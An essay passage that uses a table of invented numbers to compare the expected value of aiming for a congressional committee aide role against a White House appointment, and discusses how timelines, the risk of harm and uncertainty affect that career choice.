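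The inputs below are invented.

| Goal | Chance of reaching it | Chance of a decision | Change made | Size | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee aide | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0006 |
| White House appointee | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.00025 |
| White House appointee, for a well-connected person | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0025 |

In this example, an appointee already in office is worth about four times as much as a committee aide, because 0.5 × 0.05 is 0.025 and 0.3 × 0.02 is 0.006. A beginner with a 1 per cent chance of an appointment still does better to aim for the committee, but the White House becomes the better aim once that chance exceeds 2.4 per cent. For a well-connected person with a 10 per cent chance, the expected value of aiming for the White House is more than four times that of aiming for the committee. So even if 80,000 Hours is right that appointees matter more,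 many of its readers could do better by applying to Congress.

Timelines mainly affect the second number. If slow preparation makes the aide miss most of the important decisions, the chance of being there for one falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the value drops to 0.0002. The risk of harm affects the third number. An aide with a 3 per cent chance of improving a decision and a 1 per cent chance of making it worse by the same amount has a net effect of 0.02. If harm is more likely than improvement, the value is negative, and a better chance of getting the job increases the expected damage.

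The third number is a guess, and a reasonable person could put it ten times higher or lower. That uncertainty is much larger than the gap between the aide and the unconnected appointee in the table. The calculation is most useful for finding which assumption a career choice depends on. Someone making that choice can then investigate the assumption, for instance by asking recent appointees how they got their jobs.

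It also treats the posts as alternatives, although many White House staff come from Congress. A committee aide can influence decisions in Congress and may later have a better chance of an appointment than someone who waited for one at a think tank.
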